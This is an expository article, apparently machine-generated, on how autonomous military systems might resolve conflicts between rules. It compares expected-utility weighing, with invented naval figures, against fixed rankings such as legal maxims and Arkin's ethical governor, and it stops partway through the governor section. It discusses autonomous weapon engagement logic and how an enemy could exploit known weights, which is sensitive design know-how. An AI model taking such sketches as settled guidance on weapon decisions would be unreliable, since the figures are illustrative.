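# Resolving conflicts between rules in autonomous military systems by weighing the utility of actions

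## What a conflict between rules is, and where one arises in military systems

The rules that armed forces give autonomous systems can conflict, meaning that two rules apply at once and no action satisfies both. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) describes such a case at sea. A naval drone ship commanded by software has urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, the software receives information that a sailor went overboard earlier, so a duty to "leave no sailor behind" also applies. The sailor is between 5 and 15 nautical miles behind the ship, which has enough fuel to go back about 10 and still reach port. In roughly half of the possible cases, the ship can therefore recover the sailor and return to base. In the rest it can do only one, and the software does not have the information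 at the outset to determine which case it is in.

A rule conflict occurs when two rules apply to an agent and no available action satisfies both. The term is broader than "moral dilemma" as philosophers use it. Plato's Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. Repaying the debt conflicts with preventing harm, but almost everyone agrees that preventing harm matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* therefore counts the case as a conflict but not as a genuine dilemma, which requires that neither duty override the other. A machine needs a method even for easy cases, because it cannot identify them as easy unless someone has given it a way to do so.

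An autonomous system is a machine that, after a person switches it on, selects and carries out actions without further human intervention. The drone ship and autonomous weapons are examples. States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons when Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They took the term to mean weapons that, after activation, identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. They point out that, because what the weapon's sensors detect helps to trigger the force, the people who configure and launch it do not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances. Such a weapon can also operate where communications are down. An unforeseen conflict between rules may therefore arise when the weapon has no contact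 with a person who could resolve it.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The three basic forms of rule are obligation, prohibition and permission. *Deontic Logic* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the logic of duties and permissions, defines the other two in terms of obligation, written O. A prohibition on doing *p* is an obligation not to do it (O¬*p*), and a permission to do *p* is the absence of any obligation not to do it (¬O¬*p*). For example, a ban on ramming fishing boats is an obligation not to ram them, and a ship has permission to use its searchlight if nothing obliges it to keep the light off.

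Standard deontic logic includes the principle that obligations cannot conflict: if *p* is obligatory, then not doing *p* is not obligatory. A short derivation shows that the drone ship's orders violate this principle, even though returning to base (R) and searching until the sailor is aboard (S) are different actions.

1. R is obligatory, and so is S.
2. The sailor is too far back for the fuel, so doing S makes R physically impossible.
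3. If an obligatory action necessarily brings something about, that result is obligatory too. Not returning to base is therefore obligatory.
4. But R is obligatory, so by the standard principle not returning is *not* obligatory, which contradicts step 3.

A program that reasons in this logic cannot treat both orders as binding in that situation without deriving a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including an obligation to do any act whatsoever. Philosophers who reject genuine dilemmas keep the principles and conclude that the ship has only one binding duty, or a duty to carry out one order or the other. Those who accept dilemmas commonly give up the principle in step 3. The dispute is old and unsettled, but a designer can still conclude from it that neither the orders as written nor the logic alone determines what the ship should do.

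### Contradictions on paper and conflicts of circumstance

Better drafting can prevent some conflicts between rules. Suppose one standing order requires ships to keep their identification transponders on in a certain strait, and another requires them to keep the transponders off there. A ship passing through the strait cannot obey both, and a careful reader could find this fault just by reading the orders. The orders to return to base and to leave no sailor behind contain no such fault.

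In 1980, the American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a test to tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that rules are consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable". The drone ship's two orders are consistent by this test because the ship can obey both on any voyage where nobody falls overboard, even though they can conflict when someone does.

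Taken literally, the test is easy to pass. The transponder orders pass it too, because neither order is ever broken in a world where no ship enters the strait. Anyone who checks a rulebook will want a stricter test, which two rules pass only if there is a possible situation in which both *apply* and the agent can obey both. The transponder orders fail this test, but the rescue orders still pass, because a ship can often pick up a sailor from six miles back and reach port.

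Marcus argues convincingly that a moral code can generate dilemmas without being incoherent, but this is little help to an agent facing one. A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. These duties are consistent because she can fulfil both if her client tells the truth, but she cannot once the client has lied. For military systems, the distinction between contradictory rules and consistent rules that sometimes conflict matters mainly because it sets a limit on what preparation can do. Jones and colleagues note that designers already have techniques for removing contradictions when they write the rules, but they do not think it feasible to anticipate every way in which consistent rules may interact with an open world.

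Some clashes between written rules can be repaired by adding an exception to the more general rule. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, imagine a police robot that finds a child smoking where smoking is illegal. One rule requires it to call the police about any illegal activity, another requires it to alert the parents if the offender is a child, and it may not do both. Limiting the first rule to adults removes the clash, in keeping with the legal maxim that a specific law overrides a general one. If both rules applied to any illegal activity, neither would be more specific, so this kind of exception would not be available. Ozaki and colleagues use the word "conflict" only for clashes that cannot be repaired this way. In the wider sense used for the drone ship, both pairs of rules conflict until someone amends them.

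### Kinds of conflict

Jones and colleagues sort conflicts into three families by cause. In *unsatisfiability*, the rules' own requirements cause the conflict. In *mutual exclusivity*, the rules may be coherent, but the available actions do not allow full compliance. In *uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge creates the conflict or makes it worse. The overboard sailor, the pirates and the drifting object in the table come from their naval scenarios; the other examples are illustrations.

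| Family | Type | Cause | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | Infeasibility | Two rules directly contradict each other | One order requires transponders on in a strait, another requires them off |
| Unsatisfiability | Incommensurability | The rules appeal to values with no common unit | An order to save valuable cargo meets a duty to leave a war grave undisturbed |
| Mutual exclusivity | Resource contention: time | Two required actions need the same time | Pirates attack several merchant ships, and the escort can reach only one before the attacks end |
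| Mutual exclusivity | Resource contention: space | Two required actions need the same space | A ship has orders to recover two drones, and its deck holds one |
| Mutual exclusivity | Causal preclusion | Obeying one rule changes the world so that obeying the other becomes impossible | A ship jams radio traffic to stop an attack and can no longer send a report that its orders require |
| Uncertainty | Epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge about the world | A ship cannot tell what a drifting object is, or what ignoring it would cost |
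| Uncertainty | Probabilistic | Chance affects the outcome | A ship cannot know whether a search will find the sailor before fuel runs low |

One case can fall under several headings. The drone ship's trouble starts with an order that conflicts with a duty, and scarce fuel and an unknown position make it worse. It is also debatable where incommensurability belongs. A ship may well be able to save the cargo and leave the grave alone, and then the lack of a common unit for comparing them does no harm. It matters when circumstances force a choice between them, so incommensurability seems less a flaw in the rules than an obstacle to one way of choosing.

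Uncertainty should be treated separately because more information can sometimes remove it. If the sailor turned out to be six miles back, the conflict might disappear; at fourteen miles, it would be certain. Philosophers draw a related distinction between conflicts in which one duty takes precedence but the agent cannot tell which, and conflicts in which neither does. Everyone accepts that the first kind exists, and better sensors or longer observation may settle some of those conflicts, but they cannot settle the second kind.

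A conflict can also arise within a single rule. In the piracy scenario of Jones and colleagues, a drone ship has a standing order to protect merchant vessels in a shipping lane. Pirates attack four of them at the same moment, and the attacks last at most 30 minutes. Dealing properly with one attack, which includes identifying the boats and escalating force by stages, takes so long that the ship cannot reach another merchant vessel in time. Ranking the rules does not help, because all four competing duties come from the same rule. The best-known case in philosophy, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, has the same structure. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and threatens to kill both if she refuses.

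Some philosophers reply that the duty in such cases is to save one or the other. That is plausible for the merchant ships, but the software must still choose one of the four, and distance, ransom and the chance of arriving in time all seem relevant to that choice. The reply is weaker when every option is forbidden than when several are required. For example, if a crippled drone must come down on one of two villages, it is odd to say that there is a duty to hit one or the other.

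### The layers of military rules

A military system is subject to several bodies of rules. The most general is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which binds the parties to a war through treaties and custom. Three of its principles govern attacks. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilian objects or at civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so a force must compare two very different things. Precautions require a force to take constant care to spare civilians, to do what is feasible to verify its targets and minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be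 unlawful.

Rules of engagement rank below the law and are a military's own directives on when, where and how its members may use force. Some countries treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands, but in no country can they make lawful what the law of armed conflict forbids. Orders are more specific. A commander may order one ship home today, or issue a standing order that every ship on patrol must stop pirates. Doctrine, a military's general teaching on how to conduct operations, usually leaves the most room for judgement.

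This layering settles some conflicts easily. If an order to destroy a bridge would require a disproportionate attack, the law overrides the order. The law also reduces some conflicts among its own duties, because several of the precautions require only what is feasible. Harder conflicts tend to occur between rules of similar standing, or where the law permits either course. The four pirate attacks all fall under the same order.

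The law also affects who must be able to explain the choice afterwards. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the relevant people as a condition of lawful use, because without it nobody could establish a state's responsibility or an individual's criminal responsibility. They also found disagreement about what the law regulates. One view is that it regulates only the effects of an attack, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. The other is that it also requires people to make certain judgements, even if a machine would have chosen well.

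### Expected utility and the four answers

The proposal to weigh actions rests on two notions. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by some stated standard, which need not be the agent's own benefit. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

Suppose pirates attack two merchant ships, A and B, and the only escort can go to just one of them. Each choice is judged by how much ransom it saves. The pirates would demand $6 million for A and $4 million for B. The escort has a 50% chance of reaching A in time and a 90% chance of reaching B in time. Whichever ship it goes to, it either arrives in time and saves that ship's ransom or arrives too late and saves nothing.

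- Going to A: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.0
- Going to B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

The escort should go to B, although A is worth more. These figures are invented and leave out the small chance that an attack would fail even if no help came. But Jones and colleagues use a similar measure in their simulated piracy scenario, combining the ransom with the probability of a successful rescue. The calculation is easy because both outcomes are measured in dollars. For the overboard sailor, somebody must first decide how much a rescue matters compared with a prompt return to base, and Jones and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone knows that figure or has stated it.

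Designers who favour weighing would still supply such a figure, have the software compute the expected utility of turning back and of sailing on, and choose the action with the higher value. Others would decide before the ship leaves port whether rescue ranks above an order to return, and the higher rule would always prevail. A third group treats each rule as a default that gives way when a stated exception applies, so sighting the sailor, for instance, might suspend the order to return. The last option is for the ship to refer the choice to a person, which requires a working radio link and someone at the other end with time to decide.

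## The case for weighing the utility of each action

Weighing treats two conflicting rules as reasons of different strength and selects the action with the least expected harm. The method comes from decision theory, and *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) sets it out. The book's subject, multi-attribute utility theory, deals with outcomes that matter in more than one respect. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) surveys early uses, including decisions about where to build airports and power plants. The US Department of Defense's research agency funded *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973), which describes the models and the ways of assessing them.

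### The procedure, step by step

Suppose an uncrewed patrol ship is guarding a convoy when it detects people in the water several miles away. One order requires it to protect the convoy, and another requires it to rescue anyone in distress. The ship has no radio contact with its base. All the figures below are invented.

1. *List the actions.* The ship can stay with the convoy, go to the people, or send a drone that drops them a life raft.
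2. *Predict the outcomes.* An attacker may sink part of the convoy, and the people may die before help arrives. The software estimates the chance of each under every action.
3. *Score each outcome on every consideration.* The convoy scores 0 if it comes through and 1 if it suffers a loss. The people score 0 if they live and 1 if they die.
4. *Weight the considerations.* Losing the people counts as 1, and a convoy loss counts as *r*. If *r* is 5, a convoy loss is five times as bad as losing the people.
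5. *Add.* The expected loss of an action is *r* times the chance of a convoy loss, plus the chance of losing the people.
6. *Choose.* The action with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected utility.

| Action | Chance of convoy loss | Chance of losing the people | Expected loss | At *r* = 2 | At *r* = 5 | At *r* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02*r* + 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | **0.84** |
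| Go | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12*r* + 0.10 | **0.34** | 0.70 | 1.54 |
| Send the drone | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05*r* + 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.90 |

The best action changes at certain values of *r*, called switch points. Going and sending the drone are equally good when 0.12*r* + 0.10 = 0.05*r* + 0.30, which gives *r* = 2.86. The drone and staying are equally good when 0.05*r* + 0.30 = 0.02*r* + 0.60, which gives *r* = 10. Going is therefore best below 2.86, the drone between 2.86 and 10, and staying above 10.

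A commander therefore doesn't need to know *r* exactly to approve the drone. It is enough to be confident that a convoy loss would be between three and nine times as bad as losing the people. The choice also depends on which actions are available. Without the drone, the ship would accept a 12% chance of a convoy loss if *r* were below 5, and a 60% chance that the people die if *r* were above 5.

### Rules as penalties and rules as limits

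In the table, a rule counts only through the harm it exists to prevent. A designer can also penalize the breach itself, regardless of its consequences. Suppose that leaving the convoy without permission adds 0.1 to the expected loss, a tenth of what losing the people would add. Going is then better than the drone only if *r* is below 1.43. With a penalty of 0.2, going is not better at any positive *r*. A modest penalty can therefore change which action is best, and it is easy to count the same harm twice. If the order to stay exists only to keep the convoy safe, *r* already covers that harm. An added penalty needs some other justification, such as the confusion that an unannounced departure would cause among other escorts.

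*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a planner built on this principle and tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. A simulated person wanders between the rooms and makes messes, some of which can damage the robot or injure people. The robot has four weighted rules: keep the rooms clean (1), do not interrupt people who are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and do not injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000). At every time step the planner either follows or suspends each rule, and each suspension adds a penalty proportional to the rule's weight. The planner looks for behaviour that keeps the total penalty low, so it suspends the least important rules for as short a time as possible. With these weights, interrupting a conversation to warn someone about a dangerous mess adds a much smaller penalty than letting the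 person walk into it.

A hard constraint instead removes actions before anything is added up. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes constraints as specifications of what must not happen. If the patrol ship must never leave the convoy, that rules out going, but whether *r* exceeds 10 still determines the choice between the drone and staying.

The two designs differ most when the limits conflict. Suppose the ship may not accept more than a 4% chance of a convoy loss, or more than a 20% chance of losing the people. Staying breaks the limit on the people, going breaks the limit on the convoy, and the drone breaks both. The ship has no permitted action, and the constraints provide no way to identify the least bad breach. Kasenberg and Scheutz adopted penalties for this reason. An earlier method selected the behaviour most likely to satisfy every rule, but when the rules conflict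 that probability can be zero for every behaviour, and the method then cannot distinguish good behaviour from terrible behaviour.

If breaking each rule carries a finite penalty, the system can always choose an action, even when rules conflict. But a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. That may be acceptable for an order to keep station, but not for the ban on directing attacks at civilians, which a force may not trade for military advantage under the law of armed conflict.

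### When the scores may be added

Adding the two losses is itself an assumption. In the usual notation, the additive utility function for two considerations Y and Z is

*u*(*y*, *z*) = *k*<sub>Y</sub>*u*<sub>Y</sub>(*y*) + *k*<sub>Z</sub>*u*<sub>Z</sub>(*z*)

where *u*<sub>Y</sub> and *u*<sub>Z</sub> score each consideration from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and the weights *k*<sub>Y</sub> and *k*<sub>Z</sub> add up to 1. For the patrol ship, *r* = 5 means a weight of 5/6 on the convoy and 1/6 on the people. The drone then has an expected utility of 0.908 and the other two actions 0.883, the same order as in the table.

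The formula holds if and only if the two considerations are *additively independent*, according to *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal's lecture notes based on Keeney and Raiffa's book. A pair of gambles tests for this. In one, there is a 50% chance that the convoy and the people both survive, and otherwise both are lost. In the other, there is a 50% chance that only the convoy survives, and otherwise only the people do. The convoy and the people each have a 50% chance of survival in both gambles. A navy that is indifferent between these gambles, and between all other pairs built in the same way, can add its scores. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* extends the test to any number of considerations.

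Many people would prefer the second gamble because it excludes the loss of everything, and for them plain addition is wrong. If their attitude to risk on each consideration still does not depend on the level of the other, Panchal's notes supply a longer formula with an interaction term:

*u*(*y*, *z*) = *k*<sub>Y</sub>*u*<sub>Y</sub>(*y*) + *k*<sub>Z</sub>*u*<sub>Z</sub>(*z*) + *k*<sub>YZ</sub>*u*<sub>Y</sub>(*y*)*u*<sub>Z</sub>(*z*)

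The new weight *k*<sub>YZ</sub> equals 1 − *k*<sub>Y</sub> − *k*<sub>Z</sub>. It is negative when saving one thing makes saving the other less important, and positive when it makes saving the other more important.

How much this matters depends on how likely a double loss is. Let *r* be 5, and let a double loss add a penalty *s* to the weights of the two separate losses. If the two events are statistically independent, the chance of both is 0.012 for staying, 0.012 for going and 0.015 for the drone. The drone then remains best until *s* passes 50, ten times the weight of the convoy loss. But suppose the same submarine sank the people's ship and is now hunting the convoy, so that the losses coincide as often as the separate chances allow. Staying then becomes best once *s* passes 5. Plain addition spares a designer from estimating how often the losses occur together, which also makes it tempting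 to use where it is unsuitable.

*Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives* (Smith and Dodd, 2011) gives a military example in which a programmer who added the scores for two tasks could choose the wrong plan. The paper models human field commanders in the United Kingdom as maximisers of expected utility. In the example, a battle group has to evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and then secure two others, all within a fixed time. If the two tasks have independent value, the commander may do best to cut the evacuation short. But if securing the districts counts as a failure unless the evacuation has already succeeded, the tactical part of the utility becomes a product of the two scores, and the best plan is always to finish the evacuation first.

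### Coherence

The most persuasive argument for weighing begins with consistency. Suppose the patrol ship meets the same situation twice, and its software sends it to the people the first time and keeps it with the convoy the second. Over both occasions, the expected number of convoy losses is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14, and the expected number of groups lost in the water is 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. Sending the drone both times would have reduced these to 0.10 and 0.60. Since that is better for both the convoy and the people, no value of *r* can justify the inconsistent pair of choices. A method that keeps the same weights from case to case avoids this kind of needless loss.

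A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern makes the argument general. Its modern statement has four conditions on preferences between gambles:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers the drone to staying, and staying to going, also prefers the drone to going.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
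- *Independence*: mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third does not reverse the preference between them. If the drone is better than going, it is still better when there is a 10% chance that a storm will sink everything regardless.

Any agent whose preferences meet all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The independence axiom concerns the mixing of gambles and differs from the additive independence of two considerations. Fishburn and Wakker, who traced the axiom's history, call it the most central idea in the theory of risk since the middle of the twentieth century. They recount Edmond Malinvaud's 1952 observation that von Neumann and Morgenstern's formulation satisfies the axiom automatically, because it mixes whole classes of equally good gambles rather than single gambles.

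Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but no table lists the chance of an attack on this convoy tonight. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities from conditions on an agent's choices between acts. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it assigned definite probabilities, even to events that have never happened before.

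These results prove less than their supporters sometimes suggest. They do not determine the weights, so a ship programmed to value a merchant hull at a thousand times the lives in the water would still be coherent. They also do not require the ship to calculate utilities, since a printed table that produced the same choices would satisfy them equally well. They apply only if one accepts their conditions. People who rank some rules strictly above others reject continuity, and people who think that some values cannot be compared reject completeness. The theorems do show a disadvantage of designs that follow no stable policy, including those that let whichever rule was triggered first prevail.

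### Stakes, odds and open weights

Weighing also responds to circumstances that the rules leave out. In a version of the example with warm water and life jackets, the people's chance of dying falls to 0.20 if the patrol ship stays, 0.10 if it sends the drone and 0.05 if it goes. With the convoy risks unchanged, the switch points drop to 0.71 and 3.33. Under the same orders and weights, a ship with *r* = 5 therefore sends the drone in cold water but stays in warm water.

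Weighing utility can also give an answer when a duty conflicts with itself, as in the four simultaneous pirate attacks. In the simulations of Jones and colleagues, weighing both the ransom and the chance of arriving in time did better than going to the nearest attack or to the richest ship. The patrol ship would face the same kind of conflict if it found two groups of people in the water and could reach only one.

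Another advantage is that people can read the weights before the ship leaves port, which is difficult with human commanders. Smith and Dodd use "daring" for the logarithm of a ratio much like *r*, which reflects how heavily a commander weights the immediate mission against the wider campaign and how much he expects to achieve on each. They accept that a distant headquarters may be unable to predict a commander's daring accurately. In software the ratio can be written down, and a legal officer can ask what the ship would do at ratios of 2 and 12. This openness is lost if the weights are hidden in a trained neural network. Its value also depends on the judgement of the person who chooses the numbers. As *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* points out about software that learns its behaviour, the designer still has to write the ethical utility function.

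There is some evidence that people need help in these cases. Smith and Dodd report, from simulated operations with serving and experienced officers, that competent commanders mostly behave as if they were maximising expected utility. The experiments identified one exception, when no action did well on both the mission and the campaign, and two tolerable alternatives each meant ignoring one of them. Some commanders then became frantically over-alert or put off deciding. The experiments did not compare commanders with software, so they do not establish that software would choose better, but they suggest that an explicit method has most to offer when objectives conflict.

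### Sudden switches and wrong numbers

Smith and Dodd also find a difficulty that affects machines as much as people. In the city example, the commander must divide limited time between evacuating and securing. If he expects enough time for both tasks, the best plan is a compromise that shifts gradually as his estimates change. If he expects delays too long for the time allowed, an even split is worse than the plans close to it, and the best plans give most of the time to one task or the other. A tiny change in his weights or information can then switch the best plan from favouring one task to favouring the other. Two neighbouring commanders with nearly identical views may therefore do opposite things, one attacking while the other pulls back.

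Two patrol ships with *r* at 2.8 and 2.9 would differ in the same way, one leaving the convoy and the other launching a drone. Near a switch point the two actions have nearly equal expected loss, so the disagreement hardly matters by the ships' own standard. It may still matter a great deal to a commander who planned on both ships doing the same thing. Smith and Dodd propose shaping the mission so that a compromise becomes attractive, for instance by allowing more time. The drone gives the patrol ship such a compromise, replacing one large jump with two smaller ones.

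The probabilities may also be wrong. The standard response is sensitivity analysis, which measures how far an estimate can move before the best action changes. At *r* = 5, if only the drone's chance of losing the people changes, the drone stays best as long as that chance is below 0.45 (the estimate is 0.30). If only its chance of a convoy loss changes, it stays best as long as that chance is below 0.08 (the estimate is 0.05). An engineer might accept those margins. At *r* = 2.5, the margin is much smaller. Going has an expected loss of 0.400 and the drone 0.425, so going is better, but the choice reverses if the convoy risk of going rises from 12% to just over 13%. The analysis does not improve the estimates, but it identifies the cases in which a better estimate is worth waiting for.

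Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,000 simulated searches for the sailor overboard. They varied the safety margin on fuel and the weight given to rescue relative to returning to base. Policies near the bend in the resulting trade-off curve, where further searching brought few extra rescues, were less sensitive to the exact weight, which is reassuring when that weight is unknown.

Omitted outcomes are harder to deal with, because varying the numbers in a table does not reveal a missing column. The table might leave out the possibility that the people in the water are bait, or that they are in a minefield. In a variant of the piracy scenario, software that ignored a memo about new water cannons on merchant ships did its arithmetic correctly but sent help to vessels that could have defended themselves. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* argues that a program that weighs options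 may calculate that the rational course is something its makers never wanted, but that a fully hard-coded program may do even worse in a situation its designer did not anticipate. Any method works from a model of the world and does worse when the model is incomplete, but weighing has the particular weakness of returning a precise figure even when the model is poor.

### An enemy who learns the weights

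The chances in the table leave out an enemy's response to how the ship behaves. Suppose the patrol ship has *r* = 2, so that it goes to people in the water, and an enemy learns this by watching it or capturing a similar ship. The enemy sets dummies in life jackets adrift and waits near the convoy. The estimate of 0.12 for a convoy loss came from patrols when nobody was waiting for the ship to leave, and the true chance is now perhaps 0.50. If there is anyone to rescue, going has a real expected loss of 1.10, but the software still calculates 0.34 and sends the ship.

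An enemy can also distort the estimates. If the ship is close to a switch point, a small deception is enough to change its choice. Smith and Dodd describe two such moves against human commanders. An adversary can trick headquarters into expecting short delays, so that headquarters sends commanders on missions with too little time for both objectives. Or the adversary can put all its effort into obstructing the evacuation of one district, which makes the commander unsure of his timetable and draws him towards one of the extremes. Jones and colleagues likewise expect that pirates may use ruses and feints against a predictable ship.

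One reply is to place hard constraints on the calculation. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) proposes in general terms that an agent maximise utility only among actions that already satisfy its other principles. The patrol ship, for example, could be barred from leaving the convoy if it has detected a submarine in the past hour, even when leaving has the higher calculated utility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends the idea in a proposed architecture for defence systems. Before the system acts, software would apply the rules of engagement and the commander's intent as executable clauses. It could withhold certain kinds of force until separately administered checks for each designated officer all returned approval. Aircraft would carry some of the clauses on board so that they still applied when the radio link dropped.

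Constraints limit the harm an enemy can cause by manipulating the calculation, but they do not prevent manipulation. An enemy that knows the ship will not fire near fishing boats can hide among them, and one that knows about the submarine rule can make submarine noises to keep the ship away from people who are drowning. Constraints may also leave no permitted action. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill someone on either track, in which an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards set for it. The paper concludes that developers of such weapons need close control. Its proofs are a stronger objection to promises of full compliance than to weighing, which only requires choosing the least bad of the available actions.

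Game theory's answer is to randomise the choice. If the ship decides at random, an enemy that knows the odds still cannot predict the decision. Suppose the ship answers a distress call itself with probability *q*, and otherwise stays near the convoy and sends the drone. Suppose also that an attack succeeds half the time when the ship is away, that the enemy always loses its submarine if it attacks when the ship is near, and that the enemy values a sunk merchant ship and a lost submarine equally. The enemy then benefits on average from attacking only if 0.5*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so *q* must exceed two thirds. If the ship itself answers 60% of distress calls, the enemy's average gain from attacking is 0.30 and its average loss is 0.40. For genuine emergencies at *r* = 2, randomising in this way raises the expected loss only from 0.34 to 0.364.

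The protection depends on a guess about what the enemy wants. If the enemy values sinking a merchant ship as much as three submarines, attacking is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.4, and the 60% lottery fails. Randomising is also pointless against wind and waves, which do not adapt, so the software has to judge whether it faces an opponent. Every action in the lottery must be lawful in its own right. Even then, a navy would have to tell a family that it sent the raft instead of the ship because of a random number, which is harder to defend than a mistaken estimate.

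### Use in military systems

No public source appears to document a fielded or trialled military system that resolves conflicts between rules by weighing utilities. Secret work may exist, and some planning software may well use weighted scores without anyone describing it in these terms. The public evidence comes from models and simulations.

The closest match to the patrol ship is the drone ship of Jones and colleagues, which exists only as a Python simulation funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The British work, *Devolving Command under Conflicting Military Objectives* (Smith, Dodd and Moffat, 2008), uses multi-attribute utility theory to model how human commanders behave when success in a mission would damage the wider campaign. It draws on the researchers' observation of military personnel in simulated conflict. The model helps a headquarters anticipate what its officers will do,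 but does not make decisions for them.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, come closer to automation. They want software to run very large numbers of simulated operations and score the options on ethical measures, weighting each measure according to how much it varies between simulations. Their examples include a vehicle whose route crosses a road used by children and a weapon aimed at a valuable target beside a populated area. People design the measures beforehand, and a commander chooses from the few options the software returns. The paper demonstrates the method on a hypothetical case and assumes that someone has already found acceptable measures of ethical harm, which is a large part of the difficulty.

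Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, write missions in a command language that states goals and constraints in a form that people can read and other software can validate. They chose this approach partly because responsibility and liability require plans that people can understand. Jones and colleagues based their scenarios on these naval ones, adding conflicts between rules and the weighing of each action's utility.

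## The case for ranking the rules in advance

A designer who ranks the rules in advance only has to put them in order, without assigning weights. A higher rule always prevails over a lower one, and the software applies this order to conflicts that nobody foresaw.

### Tie-breaking maxims in law

Lawyers have long used three maxims to resolve conflicts between rules. The higher rule prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*), and the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*). In 1996, the International Court of Justice applied *lex specialis* to war. It held that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific body of law, determines when a killing in battle violates the human right to life.

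The maxims can conflict. Suppose fleet headquarters orders all ships to keep their transponders on in every strait, and a year later a squadron commander orders ships to switch them off in one strait. The headquarters order prevails under the first maxim, but the squadron commander's prevails under the other two. The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio concluded that rank and specificity each normally prevail over date, but that there is no settled rule for choosing between rank and specificity.

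Even with an agreed precedence among the maxims, they can fail once three rules are involved. Imagine that the same headquarters has issued three orders about speed:

- 2020: hold 5 knots at night in the whale reserve.
- 2022: hold 25 knots when carrying wounded.
- 2024: hold 15 knots at night.

A ship is carrying wounded through the reserve at night. The 2020 order prevails over the 2024 order because it is more specific. The 2024 order prevails over the 2022 order, and the 2022 order over the 2020 order, because in each pair the first is later and neither is more specific. Each order loses to one of the others, so software that applied the maxims pair by pair could not choose between them. The maxims are useful for drafting a ranking, but somebody still has to check that the ranking is consistent across the whole set of rules.

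### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, demonstrated an early attempt to build such a ranking into a weapon. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Their *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds, is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

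Each rule in the governor is either a prohibition or an obligation, with a logical condition that the software can test and a description that people can read. Prohibitions from the law of armed conflict are in a long-term memory, which the design allows people to change only with two-key permission. Rules of engagement for a single mission are in a short-term memory. When the aircraft's controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

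1. *Authority.* The procedure runs only while the aircraft has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility.
2. *Identification.* The sensors must classify the target with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. If they don't, the aircraft holds fire and may manoeuvre for a better look.
3. *Prohibitions.* If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
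4. *Obligation.* The absence of a prohibition is not enough. At least one rule must also require force, or the aircraft continues its mission without firing.
5. *Proportionality.* Only now does the software search for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm low.

The search starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the position with the least harm. If that harm is still too high for the target's importance, the search moves to the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack. A table sets the collateral damage permitted at each of five levels of target importance: none at the lowest level, low at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at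 the fifth. Arkin and his colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical.

Utility therefore matters only in choosing among actions the rules permit, and it does not settle all of those choices. The published search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never compares that weapon with a less effective one that might do less harm.

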